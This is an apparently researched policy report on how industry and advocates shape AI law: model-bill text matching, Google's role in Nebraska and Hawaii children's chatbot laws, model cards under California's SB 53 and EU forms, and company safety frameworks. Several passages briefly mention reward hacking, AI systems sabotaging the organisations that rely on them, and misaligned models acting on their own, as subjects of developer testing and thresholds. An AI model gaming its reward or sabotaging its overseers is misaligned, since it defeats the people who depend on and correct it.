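| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Share of all 1,804 bills |
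|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 0.7% |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 0.5% |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.2% |

At most 25 bills, or 1.4%, matched any of the three models, since some bills may have matched more than one. The model from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights group, had the most matches, and five of its 12 were in Congress, where Workday and ALEC had none. The closest match was the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, which follows the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence but leaves out its part on data security. The ACLU, one of the institutions behind the study, endorsed that bill and so had a stake in the study's subject, though anyone can repeat the text comparison.

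Each of the three models has matching bills that may be older than the model. Four of the bills that match the Lawyers' Committee's model date from 2023, but the group didn't publish its text until December of that year. Three bills from 2023 resemble Workday's model. Pham and colleagues could establish only that Workday's text first became public in March 2024, and they say they cannot tell whether the model or the bills influenced the other.

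The number of bills matched to Workday fell from five in 2024 to one in the first months of 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the drop. State legislators introduce many bills early in the year, so the shorter period probably doesn't explain all of it, but with numbers this small, two or three more bills would substantially change the comparison.

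The percentages also depend on which bills are counted in the total. About 30% of the 1,804 bills set up task forces, and many others dealt with faked images or AI in schools, so their authors had no use for a template for regulating hiring software. The study put 319 bills in a category for consumer protection and the regulation of AI systems. If all nine Workday matches belong in that category, they make up 2.8% of it.

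### What the count leaves out

The most telling omission is Connecticut's bill, which fell below the study's threshold. Maroney had read Workday's model, and The Record found key language in his bill that matched the model nearly word for word. The study did find an Oklahoma bill that the journalists had not listed.

A threshold of ten matching sentences is sensible for finding bills that borrow heavily, but it excludes bills that borrow a single important clause. A sponsor could write 199 sentences of a 200-sentence bill and take only the "controlling factor" definition from Workday. The study would count that bill as unrelated to the model, although the definition would decide which tools the other 199 sentences applied to. Another sponsor could copy ten of Workday's sentences about record-keeping but write a much wider definition, and the study would list that bill as a match even though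 Workday might oppose it.

In the same study, Pham and colleagues mapped the 60 defined terms in the American Privacy Rights Act, a federal bill from 2024, and counted how often one definition relied on another. Of the 59 other definitions, 26 referred to "covered data". A lobbyist who narrowed that definition would therefore change much of the bill without rewriting any of its duties or penalties.

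The researchers also shortened 245 bills of more than 5,000 words to the opening and the passages around certain AI terms, keeping 23% of the words on average. The software would have missed copied sentences elsewhere in those bills. The researchers used only the latest version of each bill, so they could not detect a company's sentence that legislators had copied and later removed. They compared the bills with three model texts, but trade associations and individual companies have many drafts that they never publish. The 1.4% figure is best read as the share of bills that borrowed heavily from one of three known texts.

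### ALEC's AI models

Unlike Workday's model, ALEC's Model State Artificial Intelligence Act would create a state office for AI policy and a programme in which companies can test products under relaxed rules. The four bills that matched it came from Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah. None of these states had a bill that matched either of the other models.

Two of the four matching bills date from 2024. Utah's regular session ends in early March, so if its bill was one of those two, it came before ALEC finalised the model in August. Utah passed a law in March 2024 that set up an AI policy office and a testing programme. ALEC may therefore have taken a state's law and offered it to other states, which is a common way to produce a model bill. The four matches are too few, and too close to the model's publication, to show how well the model spreads.

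ALEC also promotes a right-to-compute model bill, which would require a state to justify any restriction on the private ownership or use of computing equipment. Montana enacted a right-to-compute law in April 2025. Such a law gives AI companies an argument against later regulation but places no direct duties on them, so its effect may only become clear when a state tries to regulate.

### Google and the chatbot bills

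In early 2026, legislators took up bills on chatbots that talk to children. *Six states, one playbook*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All six were structured much like a bill that Oregon passed in March, but they added similar limits on who could sue and on when a company had to treat a user as a child. All except Georgia's also exempted chatbots that were part of another service.

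Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about any role the company had in writing the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with legislators.

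At Nebraska's committee hearing on the bill on 9 February 2026, Senator Brad von Gillern, who had just received a letter from the technology trade association TechNet, asked who the group was and whether it had brought the bill (Nebraska Legislature, *Banking, Commerce and Insurance Committee February 9, 2026*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Eliot Bostar, said it had started with his own interest in protecting children, and that he had then worked with the industry to find suitable statutory language. No one asked him which wording came from the industry.

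Google's representative spoke first in favour. A state technology association and the Omaha chamber of commerce followed, and both praised the bill for not giving individuals a right to sue. Mary Pipher, a psychologist who had not known that the bill was on the agenda, also supported it and warned that a chatbot cannot be a therapist. Nobody spoke against the bill. Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1185* (2026) records a unanimous vote and several amendments. One excluded customer service chatbots, an area where the technology association had asked for further changes. Another made enforcement by the attorney general optional instead of mandatory.

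By mid-March, Transformer expected the bill to die. Instead, Nebraska's legislature added the bill's text to a farm data bill, which the governor signed on 14 April. The chatbot provisions take effect in July 2027.

#### What Nebraska's definition leaves out

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) defines a conversational AI service as software open to the public that "primarily simulates human conversation". It excludes seven kinds of product, including voice assistants on consumer devices, tools for a narrow topic, products marketed mainly to businesses, and any feature within another program that is not itself a conversational AI service.

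If a company knows that a user of its standalone chatbot app is 14, it must make clear that the child is talking to AI and take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from engaging in romantic role-play or claiming to be human. On a plain reading, none of these duties apply if the company puts the same chatbot inside a photo-sharing app, because the chatbot is then a feature of a program whose main purpose is something else. Transformer notes that this kind of exclusion could exempt popular chatbots from Meta and Google.

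There is a reasonable argument for exempting some features. In testimony on Hawaii's bill, Google cited Maps, where AI suggests places to visit, and Docs, where it summarises long documents. An hourly reminder that a document summary is not human would help nobody. Nebraska's wording exempts features based on where they appear, but legislators could have exempted them based on what they do and still covered a companion chatbot wherever a child finds it.

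The Nebraska committee did not list the exclusion among its changes, so it was probably in the bill from the start. A text-matching program would give it no more weight than any other sentence.

#### Google's requests in Hawaii

The best evidence of what Google wanted is the set of eight amendments its representative submitted in Hawaii on 10 February. Several closely match what Nebraska enacted two months later. The amendments are in the testimony file that opens with the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026).

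| Subject | Google's request in Hawaii | Nebraska's law |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated notice that the user is talking to AI | Every three hours instead of every hour | Every three hours for minors, or a permanent notice |
| Chatbots within other products | Narrow the definition to leave them out | Leaves them out |
| Guests without an account | Remove them from the bill | Leaves them out of the rules for minors |
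| Lawsuits by individuals | Delete a clause that Google thought would allow them | Creates no right to sue |
| Time to prepare | One year | More than 14 months |

These similarities show that Nebraska's law suited Google but do not show that Google wrote it. The company said it took the three-hour interval from existing laws in California and New York. It also asked for so many changes to Hawaii's bill that it can hardly have been happy with the version introduced.

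Hawaii's committees accepted at least one of the requests. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 2388* records that they changed the hourly notice to every three hours and deleted some language as duplicative, the same reason Google gave for wanting to delete one of the provisions. The committees said they wanted to align the bill with other states' laws and remove vague or repetitive wording. The state attorney general's office had separately warned that some terms were too vague and that parts of the bill might violate the constitutional protection of speech. An amendment that resembles a company's request may therefore have had other supporters.

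Google asked the committees to delete subsection (f), which it read as giving individuals a right to sue. The state's consumer protection office asked them to strengthen it by treating every violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, so that the office could bring cases too. The office also wanted money for a technologist who could explain to its lawyers how AI systems work, since without one it would have to rely more on the companies' explanations.

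Industry opponents of Hawaii's bill gave different reasons. CCIA (2026) opposed it in April because of what it called "vague and subjective definitions". Aidgentic, a small local company that builds services on models from companies such as Google and OpenAI, had opposed it in February, arguing that it could not fix flaws inside those models and should not be liable for them. Nebraska's law instead protects the developer of a model from liability for violations by another company's chatbot. Google, which develops models as well as running chatbots, benefits from that clause in a way that Aidgentic cannot.

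#### What the chatbot laws require

Google told Hawaii's legislators that it already tried to stop its Gemini chatbot from claiming to be sentient or imitating human relationships. In both Hawaii and Nebraska, it said it referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis services, and that a law could help create a "responsibility floor" for the whole industry. Nebraska's rules are close to these existing practices, so Google probably has to change little to comply. A company that sells romantic companion chatbots, and knows that some of its users are children, would have to change much more. The law could be a real improvement for those children, regardless of who wrote it.

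Some of the protections are narrower than they sound. In its testimony, Google described the Hawaii bill as banning "gamification", meaning points and similar rewards that keep people using a product. Nebraska's law forbids such rewards for minors only if they are given at unpredictable intervals and with the intent to increase use. A fixed reward for logging in every day seems to be legal.

Civil penalties start at $1,000 per violation and are capped at $500,000 per operator, so a company penalized at the lowest rate reaches the cap after 500 violations. Further violations would add nothing to the penalty, although the attorney general could still ask a court for damages or an order to stop. Families cannot sue under the act.

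The rules for children also apply only when the operator has "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" of a user's age. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called such provisions a "technical loophole", because a company may have good reason to think a user is a child without being certain. Bagchi made the opposite complaint about Hawaii's version, which he thought could push companies to collect more personal data to check ages. A stricter standard would protect more children but make that privacy problem worse.

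MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington among the states that had enacted chatbot laws by the spring. Hoodline's *Hawaii Puts Chatbots In Check With New AI Safety Crackdown* (2026) reports that Hawaii's legislature gave its bill final approval on 6 May and sent it to the governor. Consumer and advocacy groups gave legislators a different starting point in January, when they circulated EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), which treats chatbots as products.

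## Model cards and system cards as legal documents

The model card, a short public description of an AI model, began as a research proposal, and in 2025 California accepted it as one way to meet a reporting duty. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues set out the form in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) and presented it at a conference in January 2019. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Deborah Raji, was at the University of Toronto.

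Researchers were also proposing similar forms for datasets and AI services. Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the model cards paper, had led a proposal for datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that electronics makers supply with their components. A datasheet describes the data used to train or test a model. IBM researchers proposed FactSheets, in which the supplier of an AI service would describe its performance and safety, much as a manufacturer declares that a product meets a standard. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to appear alongside such documents. In all of these proposals, the organisation that makes the product or dataset also fills in the form.

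### What the 2019 card contained

Mitchell and colleagues were responding to systems that worked worse for some people than for others. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had discovered that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face, and later showed that such systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. An overall error rate can hide this difference. If a face detector misses 1% of 900 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 20% of 100 pictures of darker-skinned people, its overall error rate is only 2.9%. A model card would give the results for each group, and for combinations such as older women.

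The card has nine sections.

| Section | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address |
| Intended use | Planned uses and users, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, and the reasons for choosing them |
| Evaluation data | The test data, and the reasons for choosing it |
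| Training data | The same details as for the test data, where possible |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests |

A model card was supposed to fit on one or two pages. Companies did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques in the section on model details, and those with proprietary training data could give only basic information about it. One of the paper's two sample cards covered a program from Jigsaw, which belongs to Google's parent company, for detecting toxic comments. The card's entry on training data begins with the word "Proprietary" and then describes the sources in general terms. But the same card also disclosed that the program's first version had performed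 badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

Mitchell and colleagues warned that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits as well. Later tools still let authors decide what to report. Google's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* (2020) explains that the card's creator can choose which measurements to display. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, also adopted model cards after Mitchell moved there. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that the sections on bias, risks and limitations remained optional and that developers often wrote little in them.

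### From model cards to system cards

By 2023, when OpenAI released a system card with GPT-4, the leading companies had models that could do far more than detect smiles or rude comments. A system card for such a model can run to more than a hundred pages. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documents for five models released in 2025 with the original card. They found the most detailed reporting at the system level in Anthropic's documents for Claude 4.5, which covered:

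- the risks of letting the model act on its own, and tests of whether its behaviour matched its developer's intentions
- simulated computer networks on which it tried to carry out attacks
- reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing what its developers wanted
- studies of the model's internal workings
- the model's own possible welfare
- tests required by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

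The 2019 card had no heading for any of these, and the closest was its section on ethical considerations. OpenAI's GPT-5 documents had the most extensive safety tests of the five, including attacks by several outside organisations and assessments of biological risk.

Results for separate groups of people are no longer central to model documentation. Four of the original model card's nine sections existed mainly to support them, while Mamirov and colleagues' scheme for grading documentation gives fairness and bias three points out of 100. The change is partly reasonable, because the developer of a smile detector, which does one job, can list the groups that matter, but nobody can do that for every use of a general chatbot.

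The poor reporting on training data is harder to justify. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the 13 companies it scored were most secretive about training data, the computing power used in training, and what happens once people start using a model. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorized answers.

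System cards often don't describe the whole system either. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) criticises most of them for concentrating on the model and omitting details of the software around it, such as who can log in, what the company records and whether it has installed security updates.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a transparency report from frontier developers whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. The law's text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lists seven items that every frontier developer must report and four more for large ones.

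| Required item | Who reports it | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Website and a way to make contact | All | Which channel to offer |
| Release date | All | Nothing beyond the date itself |
| Languages supported | All | How well a model must perform before a language counts |
| Types of output supported | All | How well each must work before it counts |
| Intended uses | All | How broadly to describe them |
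| General restrictions on use | All | What the restrictions are |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk | Large developers | Which tests to run, under its own safety framework |
| Results of those assessments | Large developers | How much detail the summary gives |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Large developers | Whether to involve any |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Large developers | What the framework contains |

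A developer that publishes this information in a longer document, "including a system card or model card", complies with the law. The clause saves companies from writing the same thing twice. A card must still include every required item, but the leading companies' cards already contained most of them. Anthropic, which had proposed that a law require system cards, supported the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) called the bill a "very light-touch approach" and noted that it set no particular standards for the disclosures.

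Of the nine sections in the 2019 card, only model details and intended use clearly correspond to items that every frontier developer must report. The law does not require developers to describe test or training data, or to report results for separate groups. Large developers must summarise test results, but only for catastrophic risks, which involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot answers medical questions well in English but gives wrong doses in Tagalog, the developer can list Tagalog as a supported language, say nothing about the errors and still meet the reporting requirement.

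The law makes it riskier to write a card carelessly. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. A developer may black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, but it generally has to describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare it with the public card.

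Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the law only requires companies to disclose what they intend to do, when catastrophic risks call for verified compliance. This seems a fair criticism of the transparency report it requires, since nobody outside the company has to check the tests summarised there.

A separate California law required developers of generative AI to start posting documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026, according to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that high-level summaries are enough, so an illustrator might learn where a dataset came from but could not search it for one drawing. In November 2026, xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, asked a federal appeals court to block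 enforcement of the law against the company.

### Two European forms

The EU's AI Act also requires companies to document general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, but in this case people appointed through a public process wrote the forms. One form is part of a code of practice for meeting the Act's requirements. The Decoder reports that 13 independent experts wrote the code and took comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics, rights holders and others. The form first appeared in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), where the chairs said it would let companies record everything in one place.

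The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary. It lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* covers a model's design, training, data sources and energy use. For each item, boxes show whether the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build products on the model may see it. The required precision also varies by reader. If training took 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the AI Office can get that figure, a national authority can learn that it is around 10^25, and a company building on the model gets no figure.

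The public does not see the form. Companies that build on the model receive their part of it automatically, but authorities have to ask, state a legal basis and limit the request to what they strictly need. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this approach with California's public report. The form's suggested answer lengths include 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process. It has no field for test results, although a separate chapter of the code covers the risks of the most advanced models.

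The European Commission itself wrote the second form, a template for the public summary of training data that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission drew on a 2024 consultation that received more than 430 responses. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a six-page document with fields for public datasets, private datasets, material collected from websites, users' data and synthetic data (data produced by other AI models). The document also covers how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

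Blankvoort and colleagues note that the Commission settled the final template in private, so they could not find out why it included some fields and left out others. An accompanying notice describes a balance between companies' need for confidentiality and the interests of people such as copyright holders. The public record therefore shows little about which companies asked for which changes. xAI's position is the clearest because it declined the European transparency chapter and went to court over California's law on training data.

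| | 2019 model card | SB 53 report | EU documentation form | EU training-data summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Mostly Google researchers | California legislature | Independent experts | European Commission |
| Status | Voluntary | Mandatory | Optional way to meet a legal duty | Mandatory |
| Readers | Public | Public | Companies building on the model, and authorities on request | Public |
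| Training data | Where possible | Not included | Included | Included |
| Test results | For each group | Catastrophic risks, from large developers | Not included | Not included |
| Computing power and energy | Not included | Not included | Included for authorities | Not included |

### How completely developers fill in the forms

In the early years, many models on Hugging Face had no card. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 model cards and found that only 44.2% of models had one. A card had a moderate effect on a model's downloads, so developers had some commercial reason to write one.

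Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most downloaded open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had at least one field about safety, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy. An earlier study found cards for 44.2% of models, but it included thousands of obscure ones, so the difference doesn't show a trend.

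The amount of safety information in a model's card depended much more on who had made the model than on how popular it was. Download counts explained less than 1% of the variation, while Meta and Google, for instance, used many more safety terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Chae and colleagues counted keywords, so a card that only warned of harmful output could score as well as one that reported a test. They found that many cards gave only such warnings, without mentioning how the developer had tested the model or how it had failed.

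Mamirov and colleagues found similar gaps in a sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% covered the model's architecture and test scores, about 65% mentioned safety tests, and only around 20% mentioned how the model reached its answers. Across all the documents they studied, developers used 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information.

The training-data summary has a fixed format, but few companies had used it by January 2026. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. The duty to publish one had applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. Providers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out the requirements.

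They did find four summaries, all from smaller developers or open projects, and a similar document from Microsoft. They graded each on up to 242 points, such as whether the company had given its name and identified its main data sources. The summary for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model got 33% and 25%. Where the template has a question about public data, Microsoft had written that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not labelled the document as its official summary, so the low grades may be partly unfair.

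The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which covers much more than model cards, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the questions, made several of them harder and added new companies, so the drop overstates the decline in transparency. Some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

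IBM, whose researchers had proposed FactSheets, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

### What a common form leaves out

Comparing models takes a lot of work when the same section has 97 different names. A shared form would make this much easier, and it can also make omissions easier to notice. A hundred-page system card can leave out a subject without most readers noticing, but anyone can see an empty box in a numbered form, or an evasive answer like Microsoft's. Mamirov and colleagues want 20 to 30 standard fields that software can read, so that regulators and researchers could check hundreds of models at once.

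The choice of fields can matter more than how well a company fills them in. xAI was among the companies scoring about 80% on Mamirov and colleagues' scale, yet it tied for last place in the transparency index with 14 out of 100. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on whether each subject was present, while the index relied on human judgement. The scales also give weight to different subjects. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 of 100 points to safety tests and critical risks, whereas 29 of the index's 100 questions concern training data and computing power. A company could cite the first result as evidence that it was open, and its critics could cite the second as evidence that it was not.

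Any template can leave out information that nobody foresaw needing. Developers now often train a model partly on another model's answers, and Chae and colleagues warn that it can inherit the other model's habits, including which requests it refuses. The 2019 model card has no field for such training. The EU's training-data summary does, because it was written after the practice had become common.

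Templates written by public bodies can have gaps too. The EU's documentation form, for example, leaves out test results. Templates also come from outside industry. Wan and colleagues, who have an interest in showing that their work had influence, say that policymakers incorporated the 2023 edition of their index into the AI Act's transparency requirements.

California's required reports may be more usefully compared with no reports at all. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Before SB 53, a developer could stop publishing system cards at any time, but it must now keep reporting at least the items the law lists, even if a competitor's secrecy makes that inconvenient.

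SB 53's list of mandatory fields will be harder to extend than a company's own card, because the legislature would have to amend the law to add a field, though the law encourages developers to disclose more than it requires. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents its template as a "common minimal baseline", but the Commission can revise the template in the light of experience without passing a new law.

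## Company safety frameworks and the laws built on them

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a safety framework, in addition to publishing a transparency report for each new model. A safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and in September of that year Anthropic became the first company to adopt such a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one.

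### What the frameworks contain

A framework is built around conditional promises. The company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for that ability, and describes the safeguards it will apply to any model that has it. For example, the first of four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. For models that cross it, Anthropic plans to maintain filters on dangerous requests, pay outsiders who find ways around those filters, and guard the models' weights (the trained numbers that make them work) against theft.

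The second threshold covers models that could replace the few specialists able to design new biological or chemical weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage the organisations that rely on them. A model crosses the fourth if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

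For each threshold, Anthropic describes its own plan and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the fourth threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not steal a model or use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research and close monitoring of its internal AI development, but the company does not guarantee that it will meet the standard it recommends.

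Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve it, and the board must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing. An outside review is required if the report covers a model past the fourth threshold and the public version omits important information, or if a trust that helps oversee the company asks for one. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December.

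The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous ability, one of which is biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Under the new version, it could release a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI removed political persuasion and manipulation from the framework, and would instead restrict such uses in its terms of service and watch for violations.

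Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels at which a model could become dangerous without further safeguards. The company has published four versions since May 2024. Version 3.1, from April 2026, raises the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new version an improvement but finds its new section on governance thin and criticises the company's continued reliance on its own judgement.

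All three companies therefore keep the most important decisions for themselves, including which tests to run, whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. They have a reason to want this freedom, since a test written into law could be obsolete within months. But readers of the frameworks can't tell in advance which models the companies would refuse to release.

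### From company policies to Seoul and Brussels

Governments first took up company safety frameworks through a voluntary agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to write and publish frameworks, assess risks and reduce them. CSIS counts 20 signatories and thinks the text probably emerged from negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. It ranks the commitments among the lightest of the texts it has studied. They include no whistleblower protections, for instance.

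The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models, which it generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act gives few details of how to do this. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice supplies those details, and it makes a safety framework the main document in which a company explains its approach.

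The independent experts who wrote the code added duties that the Seoul commitments lacked. A company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five and a death within ten. It must also bring in outside evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already considered safe or it cannot find anyone qualified. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the code's group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". CSIS reports that industry objected to the rule on outside evaluators as going beyond the Act.

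The EU code also covers large-scale manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its own framework in April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU code. It includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The EU code is probably why manipulation is included, because SB 53 has no such category. A rule can put a risk back on a company's list only if it names the risk rather than letting each company choose its own.

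Companies can now borrow from the law as well. METR (2025) has written a sample framework for an imaginary developer and placed it in the public domain. It is based mainly on the safety chapter of the EU code, and secondarily on existing company policies. A developer without a policy department can start by filling in the blanks in a text that public appointees did much to shape.

### How SB 53 came about

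California's first attempt to regulate frontier models was much stricter. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, set up a state board to oversee the industry, and placed duties on companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. Experts told CSIS that even firm supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

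Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe but wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He also warned that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report emphasised transparency and proposed outside evaluations and whistleblower protections.

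Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to put the group's recommendations into law. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. The legislature's floor analysis lists them as the bill's source. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups CCIA and TechNet said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it.

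In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill by requiring developers to pay for an annual audit of whether they followed their own safety protocols (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Amendments on 5 September, days before the final votes, removed it. According to the committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill in several ways "to address opposition concerns".

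| Subject | Bill during summer 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the framework | Testing and safeguards "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risks from models used only inside the company | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |
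| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Updating the definition of a large developer | Attorney general | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 |

Most of the changes removed or loosened duties, which text matching would not detect, and only the last change made the law broader. The committee's analysis does not match each cut to a particular opponent, so it does not show who asked legislators to drop the audits.

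Three days after the amendments, Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill. It wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. It did not mention audits but, unlike the trade groups, it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to have the power to update the rules. The September amendments had just weakened the bill on both points.

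SB 53 takes its form from company practice, though companies did not write the bill. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), California legislators credit the major developers with making frameworks "an industry best practice", but add that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

### Anthropic's proposal beside the law

On 7 July 2025, while legislators were still working on SB 53, Anthropic proposed transparency rules for use at the state, federal or international level. *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) sets out the main points, which the table compares with the law.

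| Subject | Anthropic's main points | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | For example, about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending | More than 10^26 training operations and over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and misaligned models acting on their own | Similar, plus cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight |
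| Published framework | Required, with redactions | Required, with redactions |
| Self-certification | The company certifies that it follows its framework | No certificate, but breaking the framework is a violation |
| False statements | Illegal to lie about following the framework | Also illegal to mislead about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable good-faith statements |
| Incident reports | Not included | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
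| Whistleblowers | Existing protections would apply to reports of lying | New protections and an anonymous reporting channel |
| Independent audits | Not included | Not required |

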